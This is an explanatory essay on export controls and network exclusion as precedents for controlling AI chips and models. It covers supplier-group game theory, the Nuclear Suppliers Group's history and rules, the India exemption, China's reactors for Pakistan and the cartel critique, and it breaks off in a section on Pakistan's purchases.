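# The Nuclear Suppliers Group, SWIFT and similar regimes as precedents for controlling AI chips and models

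## How states restrict access to dual-use technology

Export controls require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has kept such controls in peacetime since the 1940s. It used them first to hold back the Soviet bloc, later also to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and since October 2022 to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Governments can also restrict access by cutting a user off from a network it depends on. The best-known case is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. Both methods now serve as precedents in the debate over who should have access to artificial intelligence (AI) chips and models.

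### Lists, licences and their limits

Export controls mostly cover dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. For example, the equipment that drug makers and food companies use to grow microbes can also grow microbes for biological weapons.

Governments start with a control list, which names the items that nobody may export without a licence. The European Union's list, which EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises, runs from nuclear materials through electronics, computers and lasers to aerospace and propulsion. Entries often set a numerical threshold. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* reports that one group of states gives the strictest treatment to any missile or drone able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A licence permits a particular export, so requiring one is much less restrictive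 than a ban. An individual EU licence, for example, lets one exporter ship to one end-user outside the Union for up to two years.

Buyers can avoid a control list with numerical thresholds by ordering items just below them. Governments therefore add end-use controls, which require a licence based on what the buyer will do with an item. An end-use control that covers unlisted items is called a catch-all. For example, an ordinary valve needs no licence until the seller learns that it is going to a nerve-gas plant. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a unit of an online course, describes two triggers for a catch-all. Either the authorities warn the exporter, or the exporter finds out for itself and has to tell them. A catch-all is therefore only as effective as the government's intelligence and the company's own checks.

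Buyers can also resell goods to another country after the first sale. States sometimes address this with extraterritorial controls, in which a country claims authority over goods or transactions outside its borders because its technology or currency is involved. In 1994, for example, US controls applied to American goods that a firm in a third country wanted to re-export to Libya. Allies have tended to resent such claims even when they shared the aim.

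The last term, foreign availability, is the buyer's ability to get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls. If a Swiss firm will sell the buyer the same machine tool, refusing a license to an Ohio firm loses that firm a sale and may barely hinder the buyer. The US export-licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sets a formal legal test in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An item controlled for national security meets the test if the buyer's country can in fact obtain it from a non-US source in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. For an adversary, "sufficient" means enough to meet its military needs. An item that meets the test is normally removed from the control list. The President may keep the control anyway, but must then negotiate with the governments whose firms are supplying the substitute.

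### Two ways to shut a buyer out

A supplier group is a set of countries that make a sensitive technology and agree on common conditions for exporting it. There are four main groups today. Seven states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 nuclear test, and it had 48 members at the end of 2023. At that time the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) had 43 members, the Missile Technology Control Regime had 35, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods) had 42.

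None of the four regimes rests on a treaty. Members agree on lists and guidelines by consensus, and these are politically but not legally binding. Each government then writes the lists into its own law, decides licence applications and prosecutes smugglers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that Wassenaar has no formal power to inspect or enforce. Practice therefore varies between countries. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's scientific advisory office, found that countries differed in almost every important respect, from the number and skill of customs officers to the degree of corruption and the penalties for violators.

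Consensus makes members more likely to carry out what they agreed, but it also gives each of them a veto. Russia belongs to every group except the Australia Group. After it blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list, SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, reported that a growing number of states and the EU had adopted controls outside the arrangement. Russia has a veto because of how these groups admit members. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) distinguishes "conditionally open" groups, which any state may ask to join and which name no target, from restricted ones. CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls against the communist states, was restricted and excluded those states.

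Some controls withhold a connection to a network instead of an item. The connection is valuable because of everyone else who is connected. Such a network is a chokepoint because users need it and cannot soon replace it, and one or a few parties control it. The operator decides who may connect, or a government with legal power over the operator decides for it. The operator can enforce the decision without customs officers by closing the connection itself. The excluded user also loses more. A buyer refused by a supplier group cannot get certain items from certain countries but may shop elsewhere, while a bank that loses its connection can no longer use the network even with banks that would gladly keep dealing with it. Political scientists call the use of such positions against rivals "weaponized interdependence", and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on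 China, applies the idea to chip-making as well as finance.

The two methods usually differ in purpose too. SIPRI describes export controls as traditionally applying to all recipients and serving international security, whereas sanctions target one state or end-user to change its behaviour. Removal from a network is normally a sanction, though the distinction between sanctions and export controls has become less clear.

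Export controls have to stop a dangerous technology before it is delivered, because the harm to security is permanent afterward. The operator of a network such as SWIFT can disconnect a user years after connecting them, and can later restore access. Delivered chips and copied AI models are like exported goods in this respect, while an online account with an AI company is more like a network connection.

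### Why suppliers undercut each other

Suppose a buyer wants one machine that any of three countries can supply. The country that sells it earns 10, but all three countries, including the seller, then lose security worth 6 each.

| What happens | The seller, if one of the three | Each of the three that refuses | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three refuse, and nobody else can sell | – | 0 | 0 |
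| One of the three sells | 10 − 6 = 4 | −6 | 4 − 12 = −8 |
| All three refuse, and an outsider sells | – | −6 | −18 |

As a group, the three do best if they all refuse to sell, but each would do better still by being the one that sells. Without an agreement, all three bid. Each then has a one-in-three chance of winning the contract and an expected payoff of 10/3 − 6, or about −2.7. That is worse than the 0 each would get if all refused, but each still bids because standing aside while a competitor sells would yield −6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

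An agreement holds if a member would lose more than 4 by breaking it. Lost future business can be enough. If one breach ends the agreement, a member that cheats gains 4 today but expects to lose about 2.7 on every later contract, so its expected losses exceed its gain by the second later contract.

García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, model a general version in which two governments each decide whether to let a firm export its best product. They assume that the harm depends on the best item anyone sells, so one unrestrained seller cancels the effect of everyone else's restraint. The result then depends largely on how much governments care about security. If the 6 in the example is raised to 12, selling alone nets −2, and a government that trusts the others to refuse will also refuse. But a government that expects a competitor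 to sell should still compete for the contract, since the harm will occur anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which every government refuses and one in which none does, and which one occurs depends on what governments expect of each other. Promises do not resolve this, because a government gains from the others' restraint and would therefore promise its own whether or not it planned to sell. Universal refusal becomes less likely as the number of suppliers grows.

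A common control list shows each government in a supplier group what the others worry about. A denial notification, a member's notice to the others that it has refused an export, does more if the others also have a duty not to undercut the refusal. García-Alonso and Hartley point to the rule that the Australia Group adopted in June 1993. A member that refuses a licence tells the others what the goods were, where they were going and who wanted them. Any member inclined to make the sale must first consult the one that refused, and either the first government withdraws its denial or both refuse. The rule addresses the excuse that somebody else would have made the sale anyway.

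The incentives change if a fourth supplier, outside the agreement, is able and willing to deliver an equally good machine. If the three members refuse the contract, the outsider sells and each member loses 6, for a total loss of 18. If one member takes the contract instead, it nets 4 and the group's total loss is only 8. Refusing therefore leaves that member 10 worse off without making anyone safer. A member's gain from selling has risen from 4 to 10, and the group as a whole is now better off if one sells.

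The result depends on how good the outsider's machine is. Suppose it is a poorer one that reduces the security of each of the three by only 2. If they all refuse to sell, they lose 6 in total, compared with 8 if one of them sells the better machine, so restraint is still slightly better. If the loss is 3 each, restraint is no longer better. This is why the American test covers quality and quantity as well as whether another seller exists. Even when there is a good substitute, a control may still have some effect. The Congressional Research Service calls such controls "less effective rather than ineffective", because less total supply can still raise the price the target pays.

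In the 1980s, neutral European states and newly industrialising countries in Asia, all outside CoCom, learned to make goods on its control list. CoCom began trying to bring them in in 1984, an effort that the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) judged a limited success. Cooperation required their firms to follow decisions on which their governments had no vote. The United States threatened to withhold its own high technology from countries that did not cooperate, but its licensing record left the threat with little credibility. In 1989 it approved 4,960 licences for exports to Taiwan, which had no formal system of export controls, and rejected 12.

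### What a restriction is for

Whether a control "worked" depends on what it was meant to do, and governments are often vague about that.

Permanent denial is the hardest aim to achieve. The Office of Technology Assessment thought export controls unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run, though it recorded successes against particular items, such as blocking the transfer of solid-fuel missile technology from Argentina to Iraq. Delay is easier to achieve, and it is worthwhile if it leaves time for a useful change, such as a treaty or a new government. The length of the delay is hard to predict. According to one study of India's space programme, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a country needs fifteen to twenty years of heavy investment to reach a basic capacity of its own.

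An export control that buyers sometimes evade can still make the technology harder and more expensive to acquire. The buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller, may get only small quantities, and often goes without spare parts and servicing. It may have to use a more expensive method to make the same thing. Even when the control fails to stop a shipment, the discovery of that one illicit purchase can alert suppliers to a whole weapons programme.

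Leverage differs from the other aims of export controls. In a 1979 article cited in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the American congressman Jonathan Bingham argued that export controls can work much as sanctions do, as signals meant to influence an adversary's behaviour. The target then has to believe that the restriction will end if it complies. A government that wants to deny access permanently wants the target to believe that the restriction will stay regardless, so it is difficult to pursue both aims with one control.

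The aims of export controls can also undermine each other over time. Buyers who stop trusting a supplier build their own industry, which ends the supplier's leverage and eventually the delay that controls impose. The Pentagon concluded in 2007 that strict controls on the American space industry had encouraged competitors abroad in this way, although some analysts dispute this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its goal was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but plausibly helped if the goal was to preserve a Western lead.

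### Five tests

The Office of Technology Assessment listed five factors that determine how well export controls work: the sophistication of the weapon, the target's level of industry, how controllable the items are, cooperation among exporters, and each exporter's enforcement. This list fits weapons programmes. Extending it to networks such as SWIFT means grouping the first four factors under supply and substitutes, keeping enforcement, and adding the decision rule and the effect on the target.

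| Test | For a supplier group | For a network |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | How many countries can make the item, and how many of them are members? | Does one operator or government control the connection? |
| Substitutes | Can the target buy or build something good enough, in the quantity it needs? | Can users move elsewhere, and will their partners follow? |
| Decision rule | Can one member block a new control, or make a sale that another refused? | Who can order a removal, and who can prevent it? |
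| Enforcement | Who catches smuggling, resale and false end-users? | Can an excluded user return through an intermediary? |
| Effect on target | What did the target go without, get late or pay more for? | What could the target no longer do, and did it change course? |

The last test is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe the same target without the control. The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in technology, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes most of this lag to an economy that could not absorb or spread the foreign technology it obtained. A target with a better economy might have made much greater use of the same leaked technology.

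## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: origin, rules and exceptions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of the four supplier groups. Its members agree on the conditions under which they will export reactors, nuclear fuel, the plants that make the fuel, and industrial equipment that could help build a bomb. They founded it after India set off a nuclear explosive on 18 May 1974, in what it called a peaceful test. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) reports that Canada and the United States asserted that the device contained material India had diverted from peaceful cooperation with them.

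### Seven suppliers and one refusal

Trade in nuclear technology had begun two decades earlier, after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. One of the first large transfers was a research reactor that Canada supplied to India. The reactor came without safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. This was partly because the two governments had made their deal before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British archives, also describes how suppliers tried to coordinate in the 1960s, when India was looking for a power reactor. A Western Suppliers Group met, but France insisted on deciding each export case by case, and the meetings produced no common system of controls.

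The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, went further. Every party except the five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons. All parties promise to put safeguards on the nuclear material they export to countries without such weapons, and on equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it. The treaty does not define that phrase, so from 1971 to 1974 fifteen exporting countries met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what it covered. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, and its list as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The committee now has 39 members. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints its history and rules.

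The committee was poorly suited to preventing another case like India's. Its authority came from the NPT. France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty and would accept no rules tied to it. Diplomats at the time described the committee's list as a lowest common denominator. The treaty article behind the list does not cover technology, such as reactor designs, or dual-use goods. Safeguards applied only to the exported item and the material made with it, so a buyer could run an inspected reactor and an uninspected one side by side. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without tying them to the treaty.

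Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, discussed a new meeting of nuclear suppliers with his planning staff on 31 July 1974. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union, keeping the number small to improve the chances of agreement. Unlike CoCom, which existed to deny technology to Moscow and its allies, the new group included the Soviet Union. The Soviet leadership had its own reasons to take part after its experience with China. It began helping China's nuclear programme in 1955, but grew alarmed at Mao's wish for weapons and broke off cooperation in 1961, three years before China's first test.

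The seven met in London in 1975 and agreed fairly quickly on a list of goods and on most of the conditions. A buyer's government would promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, to guard them against theft, and to give assurances about passing them on. Suppliers would show restraint in exporting two kinds of plant that can produce bomb material: enrichment plants, which raise the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. A buyer would also need the supplier's permission to enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

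The seven supplier countries could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all of a country's nuclear material and facilities, not only the imported ones. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to make these a condition of supply. By September 1975 Britain believed that four of the seven were in favour and that two more would agree if France did.

France would not agree to require full-scope safeguards. It considered export rules linked to the NPT discriminatory, and it did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology. It was willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win business by asking less of the buyer, but this left open how strict the common rules should be. British officials tried an alternative they called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Some hoped that France would dislike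 this enough to accept full-scope safeguards for the most sensitive exports only. France still refused, and in late November 1975 it accepted guidelines that required safeguards only on the exported items.

The group had grown to fifteen members by the time the IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978, as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Members had considered Australia but did not invite it, because admitting a country for its uranium would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well.

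### Fourteen years without a meeting

The full group met in September 1977 and then not again until March 1991. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about reprocessing, and his administration moved that subject into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. By then the United States had obtained one important concession from France, the cancellation of a reprocessing plant for Pakistan, and thought it had pushed France as far as it could.

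France opposed further meetings because developing countries already suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them. Publication also let France argue, as Nye had foreseen, that the group had finished its work. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue.

Each government kept applying the 1978 guidelines, but the suppliers had no forum for extending them. This mattered most for dual-use goods. The members had discussed these goods in the 1970s without agreeing on any controls, and Pakistan and Iraq bought them for their weapons programmes. Suppliers that noticed such purchases could only raise them with other suppliers one country at a time.

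Hibbs gives a more favourable account of these years. He writes that the United States and the Soviet Union kept their rivalry out of the group and shared intelligence on South Africa's weapons programme. When Soviet officials in Ukraine shipped heavy water, a material used in some reactors, in lots just under the 1,000 kg that would have triggered controls, Moscow cracked down on them. The two accounts are compatible. The superpowers did cooperate, but mostly outside the group, and keeping politics out of the group was easier because it held no meetings in these years.

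The members met again at The Hague in March 1991, mainly but not only because of the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem for years and that the Gulf War created the political support to deal with it. In 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference had called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, which the United States and Germany already did under their own policies.

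France made the decisive change. It announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, and by then it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. Once it joined, every member of the group would be a party to the treaty, so requiring full-scope safeguards would not disturb trade among them. The United States and Britain had failed to persuade France in the 1970s, and the rule passed only after France had revised its wider foreign policy for its own reasons.

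The members adopted the rule in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. They also created a second set of guidelines there, for dual-use goods, and agreed to notify one another of refused dual-use exports and to consult before approving something another member had refused, according to the group's description of its own work in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The dual-use list had some 65 items, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. British officials noted after the meeting that most members had already announced some form of full-scope safeguards, but that the terms varied and implementation was patchy.

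### The rules in force

The 1978 guidelines, much amended, are now Part 1 of the group's rules, and the dual-use guidelines are Part 2.

| | Part 1: nuclear items | Part 2: dual-use items |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Nuclear material, reactors, fuel-cycle plants and their technology | Industrial equipment, materials, software and technology that also have nuclear uses |
| Type of list | Illustrative, with a general definition behind it | Definitive, with narrow technical entries |
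| Main test | Has the buyer's country accepted full-scope safeguards? | Is there an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a bomb programme or an uninspected facility? |
| Assurances | From the buyer's government | From the end-user, with a statement of use and location |

Under Part 1, set out in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should export trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force. The buyer's government also has to promise to accept safeguards on everything the supplier provided, and everything made with it, if the agreement ends. It also has to promise to let the supplier take the goods back if the IAEA can no longer inspect and the buyer rejects other means of verification.

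The safeguards condition has two exceptions. A supplier may make an export essential to the safe operation of an existing facility if safeguards cover that facility. The condition also does not apply to agreements or contracts made by 3 April 1992 or, for a country that joined later, before it joined. Even then, the exported item must be under safeguards, and the supplier undertakes to work towards the full condition as early as possible. Russia and China have relied on these exceptions for the most disputed sales by group members.

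The members long failed to agree on any rule for enrichment and reprocessing exports stricter than the "restraint" of the 1970s. In 2011 they adopted a set of minimum criteria, which appear in a circular reproduced by EDAM (2012), a research centre in Istanbul. The buyer must be an NPT party in full compliance with the treaty, have no serious safeguards breach under consideration at the IAEA, and apply effective export controls. It also needs an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or, for the time being, an approved regional substitute. A supplier of an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich above 20 per cent. For established enrichment methods, it should also withhold the design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable, so that the buyer can run the plant but not copy it.

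Part 1 also sets conditions on retransfer, since goods can be passed on after the first sale. A buyer may transfer trigger-list items to a third country only if that country gives the same assurances the buyer gave. The original supplier must also consent to the retransfer of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, and of material usable in weapons.

A country could meet all of these conditions and still be secretly building a bomb, as Iraq was while a party to the NPT. In 1994 the members therefore added the Non-Proliferation Principle, which says that a supplier should approve an export only when satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever else the buyer has signed. This gives officials grounds to refuse a buyer whose paperwork is in order.

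Part 2 relies on such judgements throughout. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing by a research centre in Vienna, gives examples of what members assess, such as whether an item suits its declared use and whether the recipient has taken part in clandestine procurement. In 2004 the members adopted a catch-all that extends Part 2 to unlisted items, but its wording is narrower than the main test's. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) require a licence for unlisted goods that may be for a "nuclear explosive activity", but do not mention uninspected fuel-cycle plants at that point. To control an unlisted part for a secret enrichment plant under its catch-all, a government may have to show a link to a weapon or write a broader catch-all into its own law.

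### One application, two governments

Suppose a pump company in a country outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group orders a flow-forming machine from an American manufacturer. The machine presses metal into thin-walled tubes. Factories use it to make many kinds of pipe and casing, but it can also make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

The exporter first has to find the right list and the right office. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material. The Department of Energy handles nuclear technology, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items. (In Britain, one export-control office takes trigger-list applications and assesses them with specialists in the energy department, according to the government guidance *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology trigger list requirements*.) Flow-forming machines are on the dual-use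 list, so this application goes to Commerce. If the machine fell just short of the entry's technical specifications, only the catch-all control could block the export.

Before approving the sale, Commerce should have the pump company's statement of how and where it will use the machine, and an assurance that nobody will use the machine, or a copy of it, for a nuclear explosive or in an uninspected nuclear facility. If the buyer's country does not adhere to the guidelines, the United States also needs an assurance that nobody will resell the machine to a third country without American consent.

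Officials then weigh the risk by asking whether a pump company needs a machine this precise, whether the country has uninspected nuclear plants, and whether its export controls would stop a resale. They also check whether the company has bought through fronts or been refused by another supplier. Suppose they refuse the licence because the company shares an address with a firm that buys for an enrichment programme.

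The United States now sends the other members a denial notification through the group's information-sharing system, which it runs. The notification needs to arrive quickly because a rejected buyer can place the same order elsewhere within days. In the early 1990s members complained that notices circulated too slowly, and moved to a computerised system.

The pump company next tries a Japanese manufacturer. Japanese officials find the American notice and have to consult Washington before they can approve the sale. They may have evidence that the company is harmless, and the United States can then reconsider, or they may learn what the Americans know and refuse as well. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, calls this a "no undercut policy". That is a little stronger than the rule as the Nuclear Suppliers Group describes it, which requires members to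 consult first but does not bind them to the outcome. After consulting Washington, Japan could still license the machine over American objections.

Denials can also affect later nuclear trade. Under Part 1, suppliers should be especially restrained in sensitive exports to a country when more than one member has active denial notifications against its firms.

When a member government refuses to export an unlisted item under its catch-all control, the guidelines encourage but do not require it to tell the other members. The next supplier may therefore not know that a buyer has already been refused a machine just below the threshold. The duty to consult binds only members, so a manufacturer outside the group can take the order without consulting anyone.

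### Unanimity and national law

The group had 48 members in May 2026 and has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the records, and Germany hosts the website. The members meet in full once a year and decide by consensus. Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent.

Like the rules of the other supplier groups, the guidelines take legal effect only through national law, and the members never vote on whether a particular sale should go ahead. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a country has violated its safeguards obligations, the members meet within a month to compare policies and agree on a response, but only individual governments or the UN Security Council can suspend exports.

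Technical experts keep the lists current for the members. A review from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments. The group usually posts agreed changes on its website after each annual meeting and sends a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years, as it told the NPT review conference in May 2026 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The IAEA published the latest pair of texts on 21 April 2026, with the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The changes can be very specific. The one from 2025 lowered the outlet temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, a kind of gas-cooling turbine, to match actual operating temperatures, and added helium to the gases covered.

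Each government chooses whether to adopt changes after the annual notice or wait for the IAEA's edition, and some wait longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* describes a US rule that adopted changes the group had agreed on in June 2019 and June 2022. The rule took effect on 18 August 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS promulgates CCL changes based on Nuclear Supplier Group commitments*, so some changes took four years to become law in the United States, which founded the group. That delay may be tolerable for turboexpanders, a mature industrial product.

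Members must agree unanimously to change the guidelines, so weakening them is as hard as strengthening them. Hibbs expects that, at least in the short term, the consensus rule and the precision of the guidelines will deter members from trying to weaken them. But a member that wants to make a forbidden sale can claim, without changing the guidelines, that the sale falls under an exception, and nobody in the group has the authority to rule on the claim.

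### The exemption for India

Russia did this first, in the 1990s, when it planned to sell India power reactors even though India had uninspected nuclear facilities and counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Russia argued that the sale fell under a 1988 cooperation agreement, which predated the 1992 rule. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for those reactors. Russia went ahead without providing any.

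In 2001 Russia sent fuel to two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur, this time under the safety exception. Almost every other member thought the exports broke the rules, and Russia suspended the supply in 2004. Disapproval alone can therefore have some effect, at least on a sale of modest value. When Russia invoked the exception again in 2006, few members objected, because by then the United States also wanted to sell to India.

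The United States and India had announced in July 2005 that they would cooperate on civilian nuclear power. India would not accept full-scope safeguards, which would have opened its weapons programme to inspection. American officials first considered asking the group to lift the condition for India on the basis of specific criteria. According to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia, all of which hoped to sell reactors there, insisted instead on an exception for India alone, without criteria. Several members had reservations or objections, but the United States put diplomatic pressure on them, and the group granted the exception by consensus in September 2008.

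Under the policy, members may export both trigger-list and dual-use items to India for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, if the export meets the rest of the guidelines. They must report approved trigger-list transfers to one another and consult regularly about how the policy is working. The IAEA circular also lists the steps by India that the members based their decision on. India had committed to separating its civilian and military facilities and had concluded a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones. It would accept an Additional Protocol, follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

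The members recorded these steps by India as their reason for making the exception, but did not turn them into a standard, so another country that took the same steps would have gained no claim to the same treatment. Hibbs's remark that the exception came without criteria is therefore consistent with this list.

The case for the exemption starts from the fact that India was never going to give up its weapons. The old rule had kept most foreign reactors and fuel out of the country without changing that. Under the new policy, inspectors gained access to civilian plants, and India, which was able to export nuclear goods, promised to follow rules it had no part in writing. This was a gain for the group by the supply test, because a potential outside seller had agreed to act like a member.

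The argument against the waiver is that the group exempted India from its main rule, even though the group was founded in response to an Indian nuclear test. India kept its military facilities closed, and importing fuel for its civilian reactors left more of its own uranium available for weapons. Its moratorium on testing was voluntary. If India tested again, the 2008 policy provides for members to meet if they think it necessary, but it doesn't automatically stop trade. Members that had lost some business by accepting the safeguards condition also learned that a powerful supplier could get it waived.

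The strongest objection to the exemption is that it named one country instead of setting general criteria. Criteria would have given Pakistan, or any other state outside the NPT, something to work towards, and given members a basis for refusing states that did not meet them. China had urged the group to decide on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean equal consideration for Pakistan. The exemption left China with a grievance, and Pakistan could obtain legal supply only if a friendly supplier interpreted the existing rules to allow it.

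### China's reactors for Pakistan

China had sold Pakistan two power reactors, at Chashma in the Punjab, before it joined the group in 2004. When it joined, it told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those two reactors, but it did not mention plans for more. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that China did have such plans and would announce them only after India and the United States had approved their own agreement.

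In 2010 China said it would supply a third and fourth reactor at Chashma. It told the group that an earlier bilateral agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States formally disputed this, and China, like Russia before it, produced no contract to support the claim.

The wording of the guidelines supports China's case more than its critics acknowledge. For a country that joined after 1992, the safeguards condition applies only to agreements drawn up after that country's entry. The text does not specify whether a general promise of cooperation qualifies as an earlier agreement or whether the agreement has to name the reactors. The American reading, that only a specific contract counts, is more sensible, because a broad agreement could otherwise exempt new sales indefinitely. China's silence in 2004 is also hard to explain if it believed that two more reactors were already part of the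 deal. But the group has no procedure for settling the question, and a collective finding against China would have required China's consent.

By 2017, when Hibbs wrote, members as a group had stopped actively pursuing the matter at meetings, and China had gone on to build more reactors at Chashma and Karachi. He reports that China increased its nuclear trade with Pakistan after the exemption for India. This sequence fits the Pakistani officials' prediction, but it does not show that China would have held back without the exemption, since those officials described the plans as already settled in 2006.

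Both India and Pakistan can now import reactors without accepting full-scope safeguards, but the two exceptions weakened the group's rules in different ways. The United States sought the members' permission to supply India and pressed them until they agreed, so that exemption at least came with reporting duties and a list of Indian commitments. China supplied Pakistan without asking permission or accepting new duties. The 1992 full-scope safeguards condition still binds suppliers in their dealings with most of the world, but it has failed where a major supplier had both a strategic partner outside the NPT and a reactor industry looking for customers.

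### India's application to join

The exemption allowed members to supply India but did not make India a member. The group began considering its membership in 2011, and the United States pressed hard in 2016 to have it admitted before President Obama left office the following January. By the end of 2016, it may have overcome the resistance of nearly all the reluctant members except China. China had at one point said it would not support India's bid as long as the United States opposed China's admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Later it made its consent conditional on India joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its nuclear weapons.

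Members and Indian diplomats who spoke to Hibbs thought China's real motive was rivalry with India. Membership would strengthen India's case for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which China opposed, and might help India compete with China in selling nuclear equipment.

The consensus rule makes admission more consequential because it gives each new member a veto. Once admitted, India could block Pakistan permanently. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and later became head of the IAEA, tried to remove this obstacle in 2016. India agreed in principle not to block Pakistan's admission, but China still refused to admit India.

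India is still not a member. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India and Pakistan have both formally applied and that the group has denied each bid because neither belongs to the NPT. The group's own criteria are looser. Members are to consider, among other factors, whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or an equivalent agreement and complies with it. France helped found the group while outside the treaty. The 48 member governments could therefore admit India without amending any rules, but only if all of them agreed. In 2022 the group's chair told the NPT's review conference that members were still discussing the participation of states outside the treaty.

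### The cartel charge

Countries outside the group have complained since the 1970s that a club of nuclear "haves" is dictating terms to the "have-nots". The first meetings were secret, and leaks to the press made them look worse. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and critics accused the suppliers of adding conditions to that right in a body where most buyers had no voice. In November 1975 the suppliers discussed inviting developing customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. In 1981 Britain took its proposal for controls on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee, partly because that committee was based on a treaty and so was less open to this criticism.

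The archives give the critics some support. The 1970s guidelines applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the nuclear powers in the group were drafting rules for others. One of Britain's stated aims in 1975 was to keep the guidelines from affecting its own position as a nuclear power. During the talks on dual-use goods in the early 1990s, its defence ministry worried that the new controls might make it harder to buy parts for British warheads.

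The group replies in the IAEA circular that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licences. Few NPT parties have been refused a listed item, and almost all refusals have involved states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Most members import nuclear goods themselves and must give the same assurances as non-members. The group publishes its guidelines and lists, has held seminars for non-members since 1997, and lets any country declare that it will follow the rules without joining.

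The charge is weak in the economic sense, because a cartel restricts output to raise prices, while the members of this group set no quotas and compete for reactor contracts. The complaint about exclusion is harder to answer. A country that follows the guidelines without being a member gains no rights by doing so and has no vote on changes to the lists. Outsiders also cannot check the claim about refusals, because members exchange their denial notifications in confidence. And since 2008 the suppliers have had difficulty defending their rules as a common standard, because India can buy a reactor without opening all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, which an NPT party has to do.

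## Whether nuclear supply controls slowed the spread of weapons

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons since 1945, and one of them, South Africa, later gave them up. Early in the Cold War, many people expected far more countries to build them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group may be part of the reason so few did, but the count alone cannot show how much it helped, because most countries never tried to build a bomb. The few that tried and had to buy materials or equipment abroad are better evidence.

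### Pakistan's purchases

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, gave his government the centrifuge designs of URENCO, a European uranium-enrichment consortium, in 1974. He went home the next year to run Pakistan's enrichment programme. Stewart describes how Khan used contacts among URENCO's suppliers to buy equipment across Europe. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Most of the equipment it bought was dual-use, so the list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group published that year did not cover it.

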